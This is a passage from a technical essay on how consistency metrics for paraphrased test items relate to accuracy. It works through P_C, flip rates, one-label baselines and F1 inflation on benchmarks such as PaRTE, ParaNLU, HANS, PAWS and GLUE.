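Having more than two classes doesn't change the minimum consistency of accurate classifiers. At 90% accuracy the minimum is still 80%, because consistency is lowest when no pair contains two errors. But if accuracy is 30% on both sides of the pairs, the minimum falls from 40% to zero. The 40% came entirely from pairs with two errors, and with more than two classes, two wrong labels can differ.

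The independence value falls too. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how similar the answers of different language models are on multiple-choice questions. If *K* is the number of options and wrong answers spread evenly over the *K* − 1 wrong ones, their approach gives an expected agreement of

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(*K* − 1).

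With three labels, this is 0.815 at 90% accuracy, hardly different from 0.82. At 50% accuracy it is 0.375 instead of 0.5.

The assumption that errors spread evenly over the wrong labels is sensible for multiple-choice questions, whose options can appear in any order. It is doubtful for entailment, because the labels have fixed meanings and a classifier may confuse "entailment" with "neutral" much more often than with "contradiction". If nine in ten wrong answers go to the same wrong label, two unrelated errors match 82% of the time instead of 50%, and the expected agreement at 50% accuracy rises from 0.375 to 0.455. For a task with three labels, an evaluator should calculate expected agreement from the classifier's actual wrong answers.

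P_C and the overlap measure used by Geirhos and colleagues depend only on whether each answer is right, so the original bounds hold for them with any number of labels. Goel and colleagues object to such measures because two models that were always wrong would appear identical even if they gave different wrong answers.

### PaRTE after an adjustment for accuracy

PaRTE has two labels, so the simple formulas apply. One way to adjust for accuracy is to divide each model's flip rate by the rate expected under independence, which is one minus the expected agreement. Another is to divide it by the highest flip rate possible given the model's accuracies. Verma and colleagues report neither ratio, but both can be calculated from their published accuracies and flip rates.

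| Model | Flip rate | Expected under independence | Flip rate / expected | Highest possible | Flip rate / highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.50% | 40.0% | 0.24 | 55.3% | 0.17 |
| RoBERTa | 7.99% | 27.9% | 0.29 | 33.6% | 0.24 |
| BoW | 15.27% | 49.6% | 0.31 | 91.3% | 0.17 |
| GPT-3 | 10.12% | 32.0% | 0.32 | 40.0% | 0.25 |
| BiLSTM | 16.69% | 50.0% | 0.33 | 97.2% | 0.17 |

Most of the difference between weak and strong models disappears in the column that divides the flip rate by the expected rate. The BiLSTM changed its label about twice as often as RoBERTa, but its ratio is only about 17% higher, because RoBERTa made fewer errors and so had fewer opportunities to flip. BERT's ratio is lower than RoBERTa's, because BERT flipped only slightly more often even though its lower accuracy gave it a much higher expected rate.

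Error consistency, as Geirhos and colleagues define it, is one minus this ratio. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret it for the case where the two accuracies are equal, as they nearly are here. We would see BERT's ratio of 0.24 if the model carried over its success or failure from the original on 76% of the pairs and drew a new result at random, with the same accuracy, on the other 24%.

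The new ranking is uncertain. Klein and colleagues simulated error consistency and found that its 95% confidence interval still spans about 0.2 with 400 items. PaRTE is larger, with 1,126 pairs, but some of them share an original, and the gap between BERT and RoBERTa is only 0.05. BERT changed its label on 107 pairs and RoBERTa on 90, so chance could explain both RoBERTa's lead in the raw flip rate and BERT's lead after the adjustment.

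Dividing each model's flip rate by the highest possible rate ranks the models in yet another order. Each flip contains one error, so this ratio is the share of a model's wrong answers that were right in the other wording. It is about 17% for BoW, BERT and the BiLSTM, 24% for RoBERTa and 25% for GPT-3. RoBERTa has the lowest flip rate of the five models, the second-lowest ratio to the expected rate and the second-highest share of errors that depended on the wording.

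These results are compatible because weak and strong models make different kinds of errors. A weak model makes many errors for reasons unrelated to phrasing, so flips account for a small share of its errors, while a strong model may make few errors except those that depend on the wording. Dividing the flip rate by any one quantity therefore doesn't remove the effect of accuracy from the comparison. An evaluator who adjusts a flip rate has to say what the adjusted rate is meant to measure.

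### Larger bundles and the variance due to phrasing

Srikanth and colleagues approach the same problem with many paraphrases of each test problem. If a model answers 80% of a test set correctly, they want to know how many of its errors come from the particular wording of the problems. They cannot measure this with only one wording per problem, however large the test set is.

Let θ be the share of a bundle's wordings that the model gets right. If we draw two wordings of the same problem at random, the model is right on both with probability θ² and wrong on both with probability (1 − θ)². P_C is the average of this sum over all bundles. Writing E for that average,

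P_C = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)].

If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, θ(1 − θ) is the variance of the model's results within one bundle. It is zero when the model gets every wording right or every wording wrong, and peaks at 0.25 when the model gets half right.

Let *A* be the accuracy over all wordings of all problems. The total variance in correctness is *A*(1 − *A*), and a standard result, the law of total variance, splits it in two:

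*A*(1 − *A*) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ).

E[θ(1 − θ)] is the variance between different wordings of the same problem. Var(θ) is the variance between problems, some of which are harder than others. The share of variance due to phrasing is therefore

E[θ(1 − θ)] / [*A*(1 − *A*)] = (1 − P_C) / [2*A*(1 − *A*)].

The denominator on the right, 2*A*(1 − *A*), is the flip rate expected from two unrelated answers that each have accuracy *A*. The right side is therefore the same ratio to the expected flip rate as in PaRTE, except that accuracy there differed slightly between originals and variants. So BERT's ratio of 0.24 can also mean that about 24% of the variance in its correctness came from the wording and the rest from differences between items.

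The lower bound on P_C follows from the same split. Var(θ) can't be negative, so E[θ(1 − θ)] is at most *A*(1 − *A*), and

P_C ≥ 1 − 2*A*(1 − *A*).

A model reaches this minimum when it has the same accuracy on every bundle. For an accuracy of 80%, the minimum is 0.68, whereas the bound for one original and one variant is 0.60. The second bound is lower because the originals and their variants are two fixed sets of items, and a classifier's errors on them need not overlap at all. It could be wrong on 20% of the originals and on the variants of a different 20%. Errors on two random draws from a large pool of paraphrases can't be systematically separated in this way because, given θ, the second draw is equally likely to be an error whether or not the first was. P_C is therefore lowest when errors on the two draws are independent, and the minimum 1 − 2*A*(1 − *A*) equals the independence value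 *A*² + (1 − *A*)².

Models with 80% accuracy can differ widely in consistency. For example, a model could answer five problems in five wordings each and get 20 of the 25 answers right. The table, which is similar to an illustration by Srikanth and colleagues, shows three ways the right answers could be distributed across the problems.

| Right answers in the five bundles | P_C | Variance due to phrasing | All-correct rate |
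|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 80% |
| 5, 5, 5, 3, 2 | 0.81 | 60% | 60% |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.68 | 100% | 0% |

If the model gets four wordings right in every bundle, θ(1 − θ) is always 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and P_C is 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. If it gets three bundles entirely right and splits the other two, θ(1 − θ) is 0.24 in those two and zero elsewhere. The average is 0.096, so P_C is 0.808 and the share due to phrasing is 0.096/0.16, or 60%. If it gets one bundle entirely wrong and the other four entirely right, P_C is 1 even though the model fails on one problem in five.

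The formula overstates consistency, especially in small bundles, because it allows us to draw the same wording twice, and a wording always matches itself. In a bundle with four right answers out of five, for example, the model's results match on six of the ten pairs of different wordings, or 60%, but the formula gives 68%. With *k* wordings in a bundle, the formula understates the disagreement between different wordings by a fraction 1/*k*. The bundles that Srikanth and colleagues collected have about eight paraphrases on average, so the effect on their scores is modest. With bundles of two, the formula would cut the flip rate in half, so an evaluator with pairs should count the flips instead.

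Calling a difference "due to phrasing" also assumes that nothing else changes the answers. If a language model picks its words partly at random, its answer can change between two runs on an identical prompt, and the formula would count that change as an effect of the wording. Running each wording several times would show how large the random variation is.

### The claim that robustness follows performance

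If accuracy limits consistency this tightly, researchers might not need to measure consistency once a model is accurate enough. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that a model becomes robust on a task when it masters the task, so separate efforts to measure robustness "may deserve reduced emphasis". They add that models are already reliable enough to deploy on older, easier tasks.

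The study tested nine open-weight language models on six datasets. The easiest was IMDB, where the model judges whether a film review is positive, followed by BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about a passage. The hardest was GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. The study ran 100 items from each dataset in all 24 combinations of two prompt templates, two or four worked examples, three noise settings (none, a different character in place of spaces, or random strings around the prompt) and two levels of randomness in the model's output. Its robustness score is the agreement rate over all 24 combinations.

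Across all combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. The regression line had a slope of 1.05, so each extra point of accuracy went with slightly more than one extra point of robustness. Two other measures, the spread of scores and the relative drop in performance, showed similar trends. No single kind of change was responsible for the instability, and the individual settings had very small effects on accuracy.

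Part of the relationship between accuracy and consistency is mathematically necessary. The share of items a model gets right in all 24 configurations can't exceed its average accuracy, so its consistency can exceed its accuracy only if it gives the same wrong answer to some items in every configuration. On a hard dataset, where a model is often wrong and its wrong answers vary, consistency must be low.

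Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use a random baseline to try to rule out high accuracy as the sole explanation for consistency. They assume that a model's chance of answering correctly in each configuration equals its overall accuracy, *p*, and that the configurations are independent. The chance of answering correctly in all 24 is therefore *p*²⁴. For the IMDB models, with accuracies of 95–97%, this is between 33% and 54%. But the models gave the same answer in every configuration on 81–94% of the reviews. The researchers conclude that the models' robustness goes well beyond what high accuracy alone would produce.

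But the baseline also assumes that every item is equally difficult. Suppose a model always classifies 94 of 100 reviews correctly and guesses at random on the other six, with a new guess in each configuration. Its accuracy is 97%, which gives a baseline of 48%. Yet the model is robust on 94% of the reviews, as many as the best real model, because its guesses on any of the other six almost never agree across all 24 configurations. It exceeds the baseline only because most of the reviews are easy for it.

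The same holds for any mixture of easy and hard items. If *p* varies from item to item, the average of *p*²⁴ is greater than the 24th power of the average *p*. Every real dataset has some items harder than others, so practically every model will beat this baseline, and beating it is not evidence of special resistance to rewording.

The comparison still shows that errors are concentrated on a small number of reviews. If each error fell on a different review, a model with 97% accuracy across the 24 configurations could be robust on as few as 28% of the reviews. The concentration of errors supports the practical advice that a user can expect most answers on an easy task to survive small changes to the prompt. A more demanding baseline would run the same prompt 24 times, at the same levels of randomness, and compare the agreement with that of the 24 configurations.

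The figure of 92.4% also mixes differences between datasets with differences between models. Average accuracy ranges from 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA, and this spread can produce a strong correlation even if accuracy poorly predicts which of two models is more robust on the same task. On IMDB, the models are within two points of each other in accuracy but 13 points apart in robustness. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two sizes of the same model, differ by about one point in accuracy, but the larger is robust on 78% of the items and the smaller on 56%. With 100 items, a 22-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

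Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report the gpt-oss result as an exception to a much stronger trend, in which more accurate models are also more robust. Their examples of the trend come from ToRR, an existing benchmark of ten datasets about tables. On FinQA, a ToRR dataset of financial questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash both have an accuracy of 43%, and their robustness scores are 56% and 57%. Two sizes of Llama 3.1 have accuracies of 36% and 37%, and both have a robustness score of 49%. Across the ten datasets, the correlation between average performance and robustness is 0.91.

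The full list of FinQA results is less favourable to the claim. The smallest Llama 3.1 has the lowest accuracy of the 14 models, at 4%, but the highest robustness, at 63%. ToRR bases robustness on how much the score for an item varies between configurations, and the score doesn't vary if a model fails the item every time. The correlation between accuracy and robustness is about −0.1 across all 14 models, but about 0.6 without the smallest Llama. Accuracy and robustness therefore tend to rise together among the better models, but a model can also get a high robustness score by answering almost every question wrong.

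The paraphrases in the main experiment are alternative prompt templates, one for each dataset, that leave the wording of the film review or question unchanged. The results therefore show how models respond to different instructions and added noise, but they are only indirect evidence about how a classifier handles reworded test items, such as a paraphrased premise. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also warn that their conclusions may not extend to closed models or to stronger kinds of change.

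On balance, accuracy is a good guide to which tasks will produce unstable answers, but it doesn't help much in judging which of several good models is more stable. That comparison matters more to a developer choosing among classifiers that all score above 90% on a task. In that case, the recommendation to measure robustness less seems wrong, because measuring it separately can reveal differences that don't show up in accuracy.

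### Evidence from AI agents

Two other studies from 2026 are relevant to the claim, though neither is a direct reply. Both concern agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools, and both measure consistency mainly by repeating the same task instead of rewording it.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) partly supports this. It ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks and compared each model's average success rate with the share of tasks on which it succeeded all five times. The second figure was only 1.8–3.8 points lower for the strongest models, but 26.3 points lower for a small model, gpt-5.4-mini. An agent that succeeded on 88% of runs would succeed all five times on only 53% of tasks if its failures were independent, so the strong models' failures must mostly recur on the same tasks. However, deepseek-v4-flash solved the most tasks at least once and still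 had a middling drop, which shows that being able to solve a task was not enough to solve it every time.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reach a more sceptical conclusion in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models, released over about two years, on general assistant tasks (GAIA) and simulated customer service (τ-bench). Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which barely improved on GAIA. Resistance to paraphrased instructions generally increased with model size, which agrees with Ashury-Tahan and colleagues. If robustness followed difficulty, this resistance should also have varied systematically with the difficulty of the GAIA tasks, but it did not. They measured it as accuracy after paraphrasing divided by accuracy before, so gains and losses on individual tasks can cancel out.

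Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent over repeated runs as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Their formula allows a simpler explanation. For a task with success rate *p*, the consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², which equals 2P_C − 1 with repeated runs in place of paraphrases. The scores are then averaged over all tasks. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of raw accuracy, but a model with overall accuracy *A* can't score below (2*A* − 1)². This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy and 0.64 at either 10% or 90%. A small model that fails almost every task can therefore look more consistent than a larger one that succeeds about half the time.

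## Why a classifier that always gives one label scores well

A classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly consistent, because rewording an input can't change its answer. It is also right half the time on a balanced test with two labels. Similarly, an agent that fails almost every task can look consistent because its results hardly vary.

### Scores on balanced pairs

Suppose an entailment test has 50 items whose correct label is "entailed" and 50 whose correct label is "not entailed", and each item is paired with one variant that has the same correct label. A classifier that always answers "entailed" gets both members right in 50 pairs and both wrong in the other 50, so it never gets only one member of a pair right.

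| Measure | Score | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on originals and on variants | 50% | Half the items have the label it always gives |
| Agreement rate | 100% | Its label never changes |
| Flip rate | 0% | Its label never changes |
| Accuracy difference | 0 points | Originals and variants have the same correct labels |
| Conditional failure rate | 0% | No item goes from right to wrong |
| All-correct rate | 50% | If it is right on one member, it is right on both |
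| P_C | 1 | Every pair is right twice or wrong twice |
| Share of variance due to phrasing | 0% | Correctness varies only between pairs, never within one |

These scores correctly show that rewording has no effect on this classifier. They mislead when someone takes them as evidence that it recognises the same meaning in different words, because a perfect classifier would have the same agreement rate, flip rate, accuracy difference, conditional failure rate and P_C. Only accuracy and the all-correct rate differ, and both are 50% for this classifier and 100% for a perfect one. The share of variance due to phrasing, in the last row of the table, doesn't help because it is undefined for a perfect classifier, whose results don't vary.

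Adjusting for accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. Two unrelated sets of answers, each with 50% accuracy, would differ on half the pairs. The one-label classifier never changes its answer, so the ratio of its flip rate to this expected rate is zero, the best possible score.

The all-correct rate is more informative, but a one-label classifier with 50% accuracy also has an all-correct rate of 50%, the highest possible at that accuracy. In the study by Verma and colleagues, the bag-of-words model had an all-correct rate of 46.7% and the BiLSTM 43.1%. If the classes in their test set are about evenly split, always answering "entailed" would beat both. The advantage grows with the number of variants, because each new variant can lower the all-correct rate of a classifier that responds to the text, but not that of a one-label classifier.

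With three equally common labels, accuracy and the all-correct rate both fall to 33.3%, and the other scores in the table stay the same.

A classifier that always gives one label is a particular problem for P_C, which is meant to help separate two kinds of failure. Srikanth and colleagues compare a language model to a child who gets a word problem about 7 + 7 wrong. The child may have misunderstood the text or may be unable to add. If a model is right on every wording of a problem or wrong on every wording, the wording did not cause its errors, which suggests that its reasoning is at fault. But a child who writes "14" under every problem without reading it would also have a P_C of 1. The score correctly rules out wording as the cause of the child's errors, but it doesn't show that the child understood any of the text.

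### Winogender and ParaRel

At least two benchmarks address this problem openly. One is SuperGLUE, the 2019 successor to GLUE, which includes a test for gender bias called Winogender. In SuperGLUE's version, the premise contains a pronoun and the hypothesis names a person the pronoun might refer to. The items come in pairs that differ only in the gender of the pronoun. For example, an engineer tells a client that "she" or "he" would need more time to complete a project. The correct label is the same in both cases, so the second item is a label-preserving variant of the first, though not a paraphrase. The gender parity score is an agreement rate, the share of pairs on which the model gives both items the same label.

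Wang and colleagues warn in *SuperGLUE* that a system can get a perfect parity score by guessing the same class every time, so a high score is "meaningless unless accompanied by high accuracy".

| System | Gender parity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent class | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Bag of words | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| BERT | 97.8% | 51.7% |
| BERT with extra training on related data | 99.4% | 51.4% |
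| People (estimate) | 99.3% | 99.7% |

Judged by parity alone, the most-frequent-class baseline is less biased than people are. Wang and colleagues attribute the models' high parity scores to near-chance accuracy. That explanation is incomplete, because a model that tossed a coin for each item would also be 50% accurate, but its parity would be only 50%. High parity with chance accuracy means that the answers depend on something the pronoun doesn't affect. BERT changed its label on 2.2% of pairs, was right on both members of 50.6% and was wrong on both members of 47.2%. Those figures fit a model that almost always gives one label, but they also fit one that uses some irrelevant feature other than the pronoun.

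Wang and colleagues add that a poor parity score is clear evidence of bias, but a good one doesn't show that a model is unbiased.

Later models did better than chance on Winogender, which makes their parity scores easier to interpret. In *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022) tested eight models from three families and found that both accuracy and parity rose with size within each family. They also measured the share of each model's errors that depended on the pronoun, meaning that the model was right on the other member of the pair. This share rose from 20% to 41% across three sizes of DeBERTa and from 17% to 22% across two sizes of RoBERTa, with no steady trend for T5.

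That share equals the flip rate divided by the highest possible flip rate. This ratio was also higher for the strong models on paraphrased entailment, because they make few errors of other kinds. A one-label classifier would score 0% and appear less biased than all eight models. This arithmetic doesn't explain Tal and colleagues' second finding, that as models grew, a larger share of their gender-dependent errors followed the stereotype for the occupation. In the largest DeBERTa, all of them did.

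ParaRel, the set of reworded factual statements from Elazar and colleagues, includes a majority baseline that always gives the most common answer for each type of fact. For example, it would name the same television network for every programme. Rewording a statement never changes the baseline's answer, so it scores 100% on consistency. It scores 23.1% on both accuracy and the all-correct rate.

The baseline's all-correct rate is higher than those of three of the seven models in the study. RoBERTa-base reached 16.4%, ALBERT-base 16.7% and RoBERTa-large 22.5%, although all three were more accurate than the baseline on the standard wording, by 7 to 20 points. These models gave correct answers that the baseline couldn't give, but failed to give them in at least one wording. Their all-correct rates alone give a reader no reason to think they had learned more than a list of the most common answers.

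### The ParaNLU experiments

Srikanth and colleagues measured P_C on ParaNLU, a collection of 1,000 reasoning problems with 7,782 paraphrases written by people. The problems come in equal numbers from four datasets. One dataset tests abductive inference, which means choosing the more plausible of two explanations for a pair of observations. In one problem, George decides to buy a TV, and it turns out just as he'd hoped. The model has to decide which is more plausible, that the TV had a cracked screen or that George unpacked it and placed it where he wanted it.

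The other three datasets, δ-SNLI, δ-ATOMIC and δ-SOCIAL, test defeasible inference, in which a new fact makes a hypothesis more or less likely, as in the earlier example of the man who got a discount. Every problem has two possible answers. The paraphrases change only the two explanations or the new fact.

To cover the whole range of difficulty, Srikanth and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model and sampled problems evenly across its levels of confidence in the correct answer. This over-represents problems that are hard for RoBERTa, which classified only 54–57% of the paraphrases correctly. They therefore also report corrected scores, which weight problems by how common their confidence level is in the full test set. The table gives corrected accuracy on the paraphrases, then corrected P_C, both in per cent.

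| Model | Abductive | δ-SNLI | δ-ATOMIC | δ-SOCIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 52.4 / 100 | 52.6 / 80.9 | 53.2 / 76.5 | 54.9 / 78.5 |
| BiLSTM | 51.6 / 100 | 60.4 / 74.2 | 61.1 / 74.8 | 59.7 / 72.8 |
| RoBERTa | 81.5 / 86.3 | 84.6 / 90.1 | 77.9 / 87.1 | 87.8 / 91.9 |
| RoBERTa, all defeasible data | – | 81.5 / 88.6 | 78.8 / 86.8 | 83.3 / 87.7 |
| DeBERTa | 77.3 / 79.7 | 80.5 / 84.1 | 81.8 / 87.3 | 78.6 / 83.7 |
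| GPT-3 Curie | 51.4 / 79.1 | 51.3 / 88.0 | 50.6 / 89.6 | 53.0 / 90.9 |

On abductive inference, the bag-of-words model and the BiLSTM are perfectly consistent but barely more accurate than chance. A classifier that always gives one label would score this way, but Srikanth and colleagues don't explain the results. On the same test set, two such classifiers would have either equal accuracies or accuracies that add up to 100%. These two models score 52.4% and 51.6%, so at least one of them must have varied its answers, unless they saw the explanations in different orders. It could have based its choice on the two observations, which the paraphrases never change. Either way, a P_C of 100% here means that the wording of the explanations had no effect on the model's choice between them.

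GPT-3 Curie, one of the weaker versions of GPT-3, was given 36 worked examples in its prompt instead of being trained on these tasks. On the defeasible datasets, its corrected P_C is 88–91%, about the same as RoBERTa's, while its accuracy is 50.6–53.0%. Srikanth and colleagues describe its consistency as competitive with that of a RoBERTa model trained on thousands of examples, but the RoBERTa model's accuracy is much higher, at 78–88%.

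Adjusting for accuracy makes the comparison worse. The calculated share of variance due to phrasing on the defeasible datasets is 18–24% for Curie and 37–38% for RoBERTa. Curie appears less sensitive to phrasing because its many errors have little to do with it.

Curie may have had a strong preference for one answer. A model that ignored its input and gave one label with 94% probability would have a P_C of about 89% and an accuracy of 50% on balanced data. Alternatively, Curie might have made real but mistaken judgements and repeated them across paraphrases. Accuracy and P_C can't distinguish these explanations, but counting how often Curie gave each label would help.

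Srikanth and colleagues recommend reading P_C together with accuracy, and highlight the models that no other model beats on both. This is a sensible way to show a trade-off, but it can't exclude a one-label classifier. No model can have a P_C above 100%, so a perfectly consistent model is never beaten on both scores, however inaccurate it is. On abductive inference, the bag-of-words model qualifies for highlighting in this way, alongside RoBERTa.

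### Consistency before and after learning

The clearest evidence of one-label behaviour in ParaNLU comes from an experiment in which Srikanth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the training examples for each defeasible dataset. With 5% or less, the models were highly consistent because, the researchers explain, they made the same prediction for every example. They were therefore right about half the time.

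With more training data, accuracy rose and P_C fell. Srikanth and colleagues explain that the model was learning to make finer distinctions, which gave it more opportunities to give inconsistent answers. Someone who looked only at P_C would conclude that training had made the model less robust, and a developer who picked the version with the highest P_C would choose one that had not learned the task. The fall from 100% was a sign of progress because the model had started to respond to differences between inputs, though sometimes to the wrong ones.

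Changing the amount of pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from unlabelled text, gave a different pattern. The researchers compared versions of RoBERTa pretrained on between 1 million and about 30 billion tokens (words or parts of words), after training them all on the same task data. Accuracy and P_C both rose with more pretraining. The share of variance due to phrasing fell quickly up to 100 million tokens and then levelled off. Since accuracy also improved, a drift towards one label can't explain the gain in consistency.

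The researchers generated and checked another 7,295 paraphrases by machine, and RoBERTa was more consistent on these than on the human paraphrases in every dataset except δ-SOCIAL. The human paraphrases differed more from the originals in vocabulary and sentence structure, so a test that relies on machine paraphrases may make a model look more consistent than it is. A one-label classifier would be 100% consistent on both sets, so a gap between them is at least a sign that the model's output depends on the part of the problem that changed.

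Srikanth and colleagues also checked whether the inconsistency came from give-away words in the original items. They trained a second model on the new fact alone, without the premise or hypothesis, and treated the problems it got right as likely to contain give-aways. On δ-SNLI, the full model's corrected P_C was 91.4% for problems with likely give-aways and 84.0% for the others. On δ-SOCIAL, it was 90.9% with likely give-aways and 93.5% without. Give-away words can't be the main source of inconsistency if the model is just as inconsistent without them.

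### What one label scores on accuracy

If P_C and the agreement rate can't detect a one-label classifier, we have to use accuracy. How well that works depends on the class balance, which varies widely between benchmarks.

Two of the datasets in the table below contain sentence pairs with nearly the same words but often different meanings. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduces a paraphrase identification test with pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?", which are not paraphrases. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduces HANS, an entailment test with premises such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the false conclusion "The doctor paid the actor".

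| Test | Label always given | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WNLI, test set | Not entailment | 65.1% |
| MRPC | Equivalent | 68% |
| PAWS, Quora questions | Not paraphrase | 68.7% |
| PAWS, Wikipedia sentences | Not paraphrase | 55.8% |
| HANS, entailed half | Entailment | 100% |
| HANS, other half | Entailment | 0% |
| HANS, whole set | Entailment | 50% |

The two PAWS figures differ because of how Zhang and colleagues made the pairs. Swapping words within a sentence usually changes its meaning, so 67% of the swapped Quora pairs and 88% of the swapped Wikipedia pairs were not paraphrases. They balanced the Wikipedia set by adding pairs made by translating sentences into German and back, and 95% of these were paraphrases. They didn't do this for the Quora questions because the translation system handled them poorly. As a result, the same one-label classifier scores 13 points higher on the Quora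 part than on the Wikipedia part.

Many teams submitted majority-class predictions for WNLI, as did the benchmark's creators. In *GLUE*, Wang and colleagues tested 17 baseline systems, and none did better on WNLI than always predicting the most frequent class. They replaced the systems' predictions with the majority class, so all 17 have a score of 65.1%. The decision was open and reasonable, but it means that one of the nine task scores in each system's GLUE average came from a classifier that ignored the text.

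Some hypotheses in the WNLI development set also appear in the training set with the opposite label. A model that had memorised the training examples could therefore score far below 50%, worse than a classifier that always gives one label. Systems using additional training data still raised the best WNLI score to 90.4% within a few months in 2019, according to *SuperGLUE*.

### Why F1 makes the score look better

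A classifier that always gives one label can score even higher on F1 than on accuracy. Yet researchers often report F1 for unbalanced data because a classifier that ignores the rarer class can have high accuracy. *GLUE* (Wang et al.) reports both scores on MRPC for this reason.

To calculate F1, the evaluator chooses one label as the positive class. On MRPC this is "equivalent". Precision is the share of the items labelled positive that really are positive, and recall is the share of the positive items that the classifier labels positive. F1 combines them:

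F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Let *p* be the share of test items that are positive. A classifier that labels everything positive finds every positive item, so its recall is 1. Its precision is *p*, because that is the share of positives among all the items. Therefore

F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*).

For MRPC, where *p* is 0.68, this classifier's F1 is 1.36/1.68, or 81%. Its accuracy is *p*, so F1 exceeds accuracy by *p*(1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*), or about 13 points here. F1 is higher because it doesn't count correctly labelled negative items, which this classifier never produces.

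F1 can even rank the one-label classifier above a more accurate one. Suppose a classifier is right on 75% of both the equivalent pairs and the others. Out of 100 MRPC pairs, it correctly labels 51 of the 68 equivalent pairs and 24 of the 32 others. Its accuracy is 75%, seven points above the one-label classifier's 68%. But it misses 17 equivalent pairs and wrongly labels 8 others as equivalent, so its F1 is 102/127, or 80.3%, slightly below the 81% for always answering "equivalent".

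Real systems have scored in this range. Five of the six GLUE baselines trained separately on each task had an F1 of 79.4–80.8% and an accuracy of 68.5–69.3% on the MRPC test set. If the test set has roughly the same class balance as the whole corpus, these systems did about as well as a classifier that labels every pair equivalent. A reader who didn't know how that classifier scores would think an F1 of 80% was respectable.

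The F1 of a classifier that always gives one label depends on whether that label counts as positive. On QQP, 63% of the pairs are not equivalent, and "equivalent" is the positive class. A classifier that always answers "not equivalent" is 63% accurate but has an F1 of zero, because it never finds a positive item. One that always answers "equivalent" is only 37% accurate but has an F1 of 54%. A fair baseline for F1 is therefore the higher of the two classifiers' F1 scores.

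In MultiRC, a task in *SuperGLUE*, each question has several candidate answers, and the system labels each answer true or false. The majority baseline has an F1 of 61.1% over all the answers, but it labels every answer correctly for only 0.3% of the questions. BERT's F1 is only about nine points higher, at 70.0%, yet it gets 24.0% of the questions completely right. The bag-of-words model has an F1 of 0.0%, which is what a classifier would get by answering "false" every time.

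The F1 on MultiRC also affects the overall ranking. The majority baseline averages 47.1 across the eight SuperGLUE tasks, compared with 44.3 for the bag-of-words model. Without MultiRC, the bag-of-words model would be ahead by more than a point. It learned something about several of the tasks but still ranks below the baseline, largely because its most frequent label on MultiRC differs from the baseline's.

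Averaging F1 over all classes, weighted equally, largely removes the problem. SuperGLUE does this for CommitmentBank (CB), an entailment task with three labels, where the majority baseline is 48.4% accurate. The baseline's F1 is 65% on the most common class but zero on the other two, so its average is only 21.7%.

### Classifiers that give one label on part of the input

A classifier can distinguish inputs well on one test and give nearly every input the same label on another. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on QQP, where its accuracy was over 90%. On the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions, its accuracy was 33%. Only 31.3% of those pairs are paraphrases, so a classifier that labeled every pair a paraphrase would score about the same. Zhang and colleagues observe that models trained on the existing datasets tend to label any pair with high word overlap as a paraphrase.

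That habit worked on QQP, which contains only about 1,000 pairs with exactly the same words in a different order, 80% of them paraphrases. Training on QQP therefore did little to teach the model the difference between flights from New York to Florida and flights from Florida to New York. BERT was able to learn the distinction, though. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, its accuracy on PAWS rose to 85% without any loss on QQP.

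McCoy and colleagues found the same pattern in entailment. They generated 30,000 HANS items from templates in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The correct label is "entailment" for half of them. They tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, that had all scored well on MNLI's test set. On HANS, the models nearly always predicted entailment, so their accuracy was close to 100% on the half where that label was correct and below 10% in most categories of the other half, where guessing would have given 50%.

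The models' separate accuracies on the two halves of HANS show that they were applying a rule. An evaluator who reported only the overall accuracy, which was near 50%, might think that they were guessing. BERT did not always follow the rule. It correctly rejected 39% of inferences like the one from "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" to "The actor saw the doctor", but it rejected none of those that only swapped the subject and object.

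A classifier that relies on word overlap is harder to detect than one that always gives a single label. It has high accuracy on the original test set and its predictions there are varied, so comparing it with the majority baseline or counting its labels would not reveal the problem. On items with high word overlap, it would be almost perfectly consistent under any rewording that kept the overlap, regardless of the correct answers.

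### How a classifier comes to give one label

Training can produce one-label output without anything going visibly wrong. During training, a classifier usually gives each label a probability, and the training procedure penalises it for giving the correct label a low one. Suppose a model hasn't yet learned to tell its inputs apart and gives every item the same probability *q* of being "equivalent". If a share *p* of the training items are equivalent, the usual average penalty is

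−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*).

This is lowest when *q* = *p*. With MRPC's balance of 68%, the model would learn to give "equivalent" a probability of 0.68 for every pair. It predicts the more probable label, so it would answer "equivalent" every time. With balanced classes, *q* would settle near 0.5, and a small deviation in either direction would give every item the same label.

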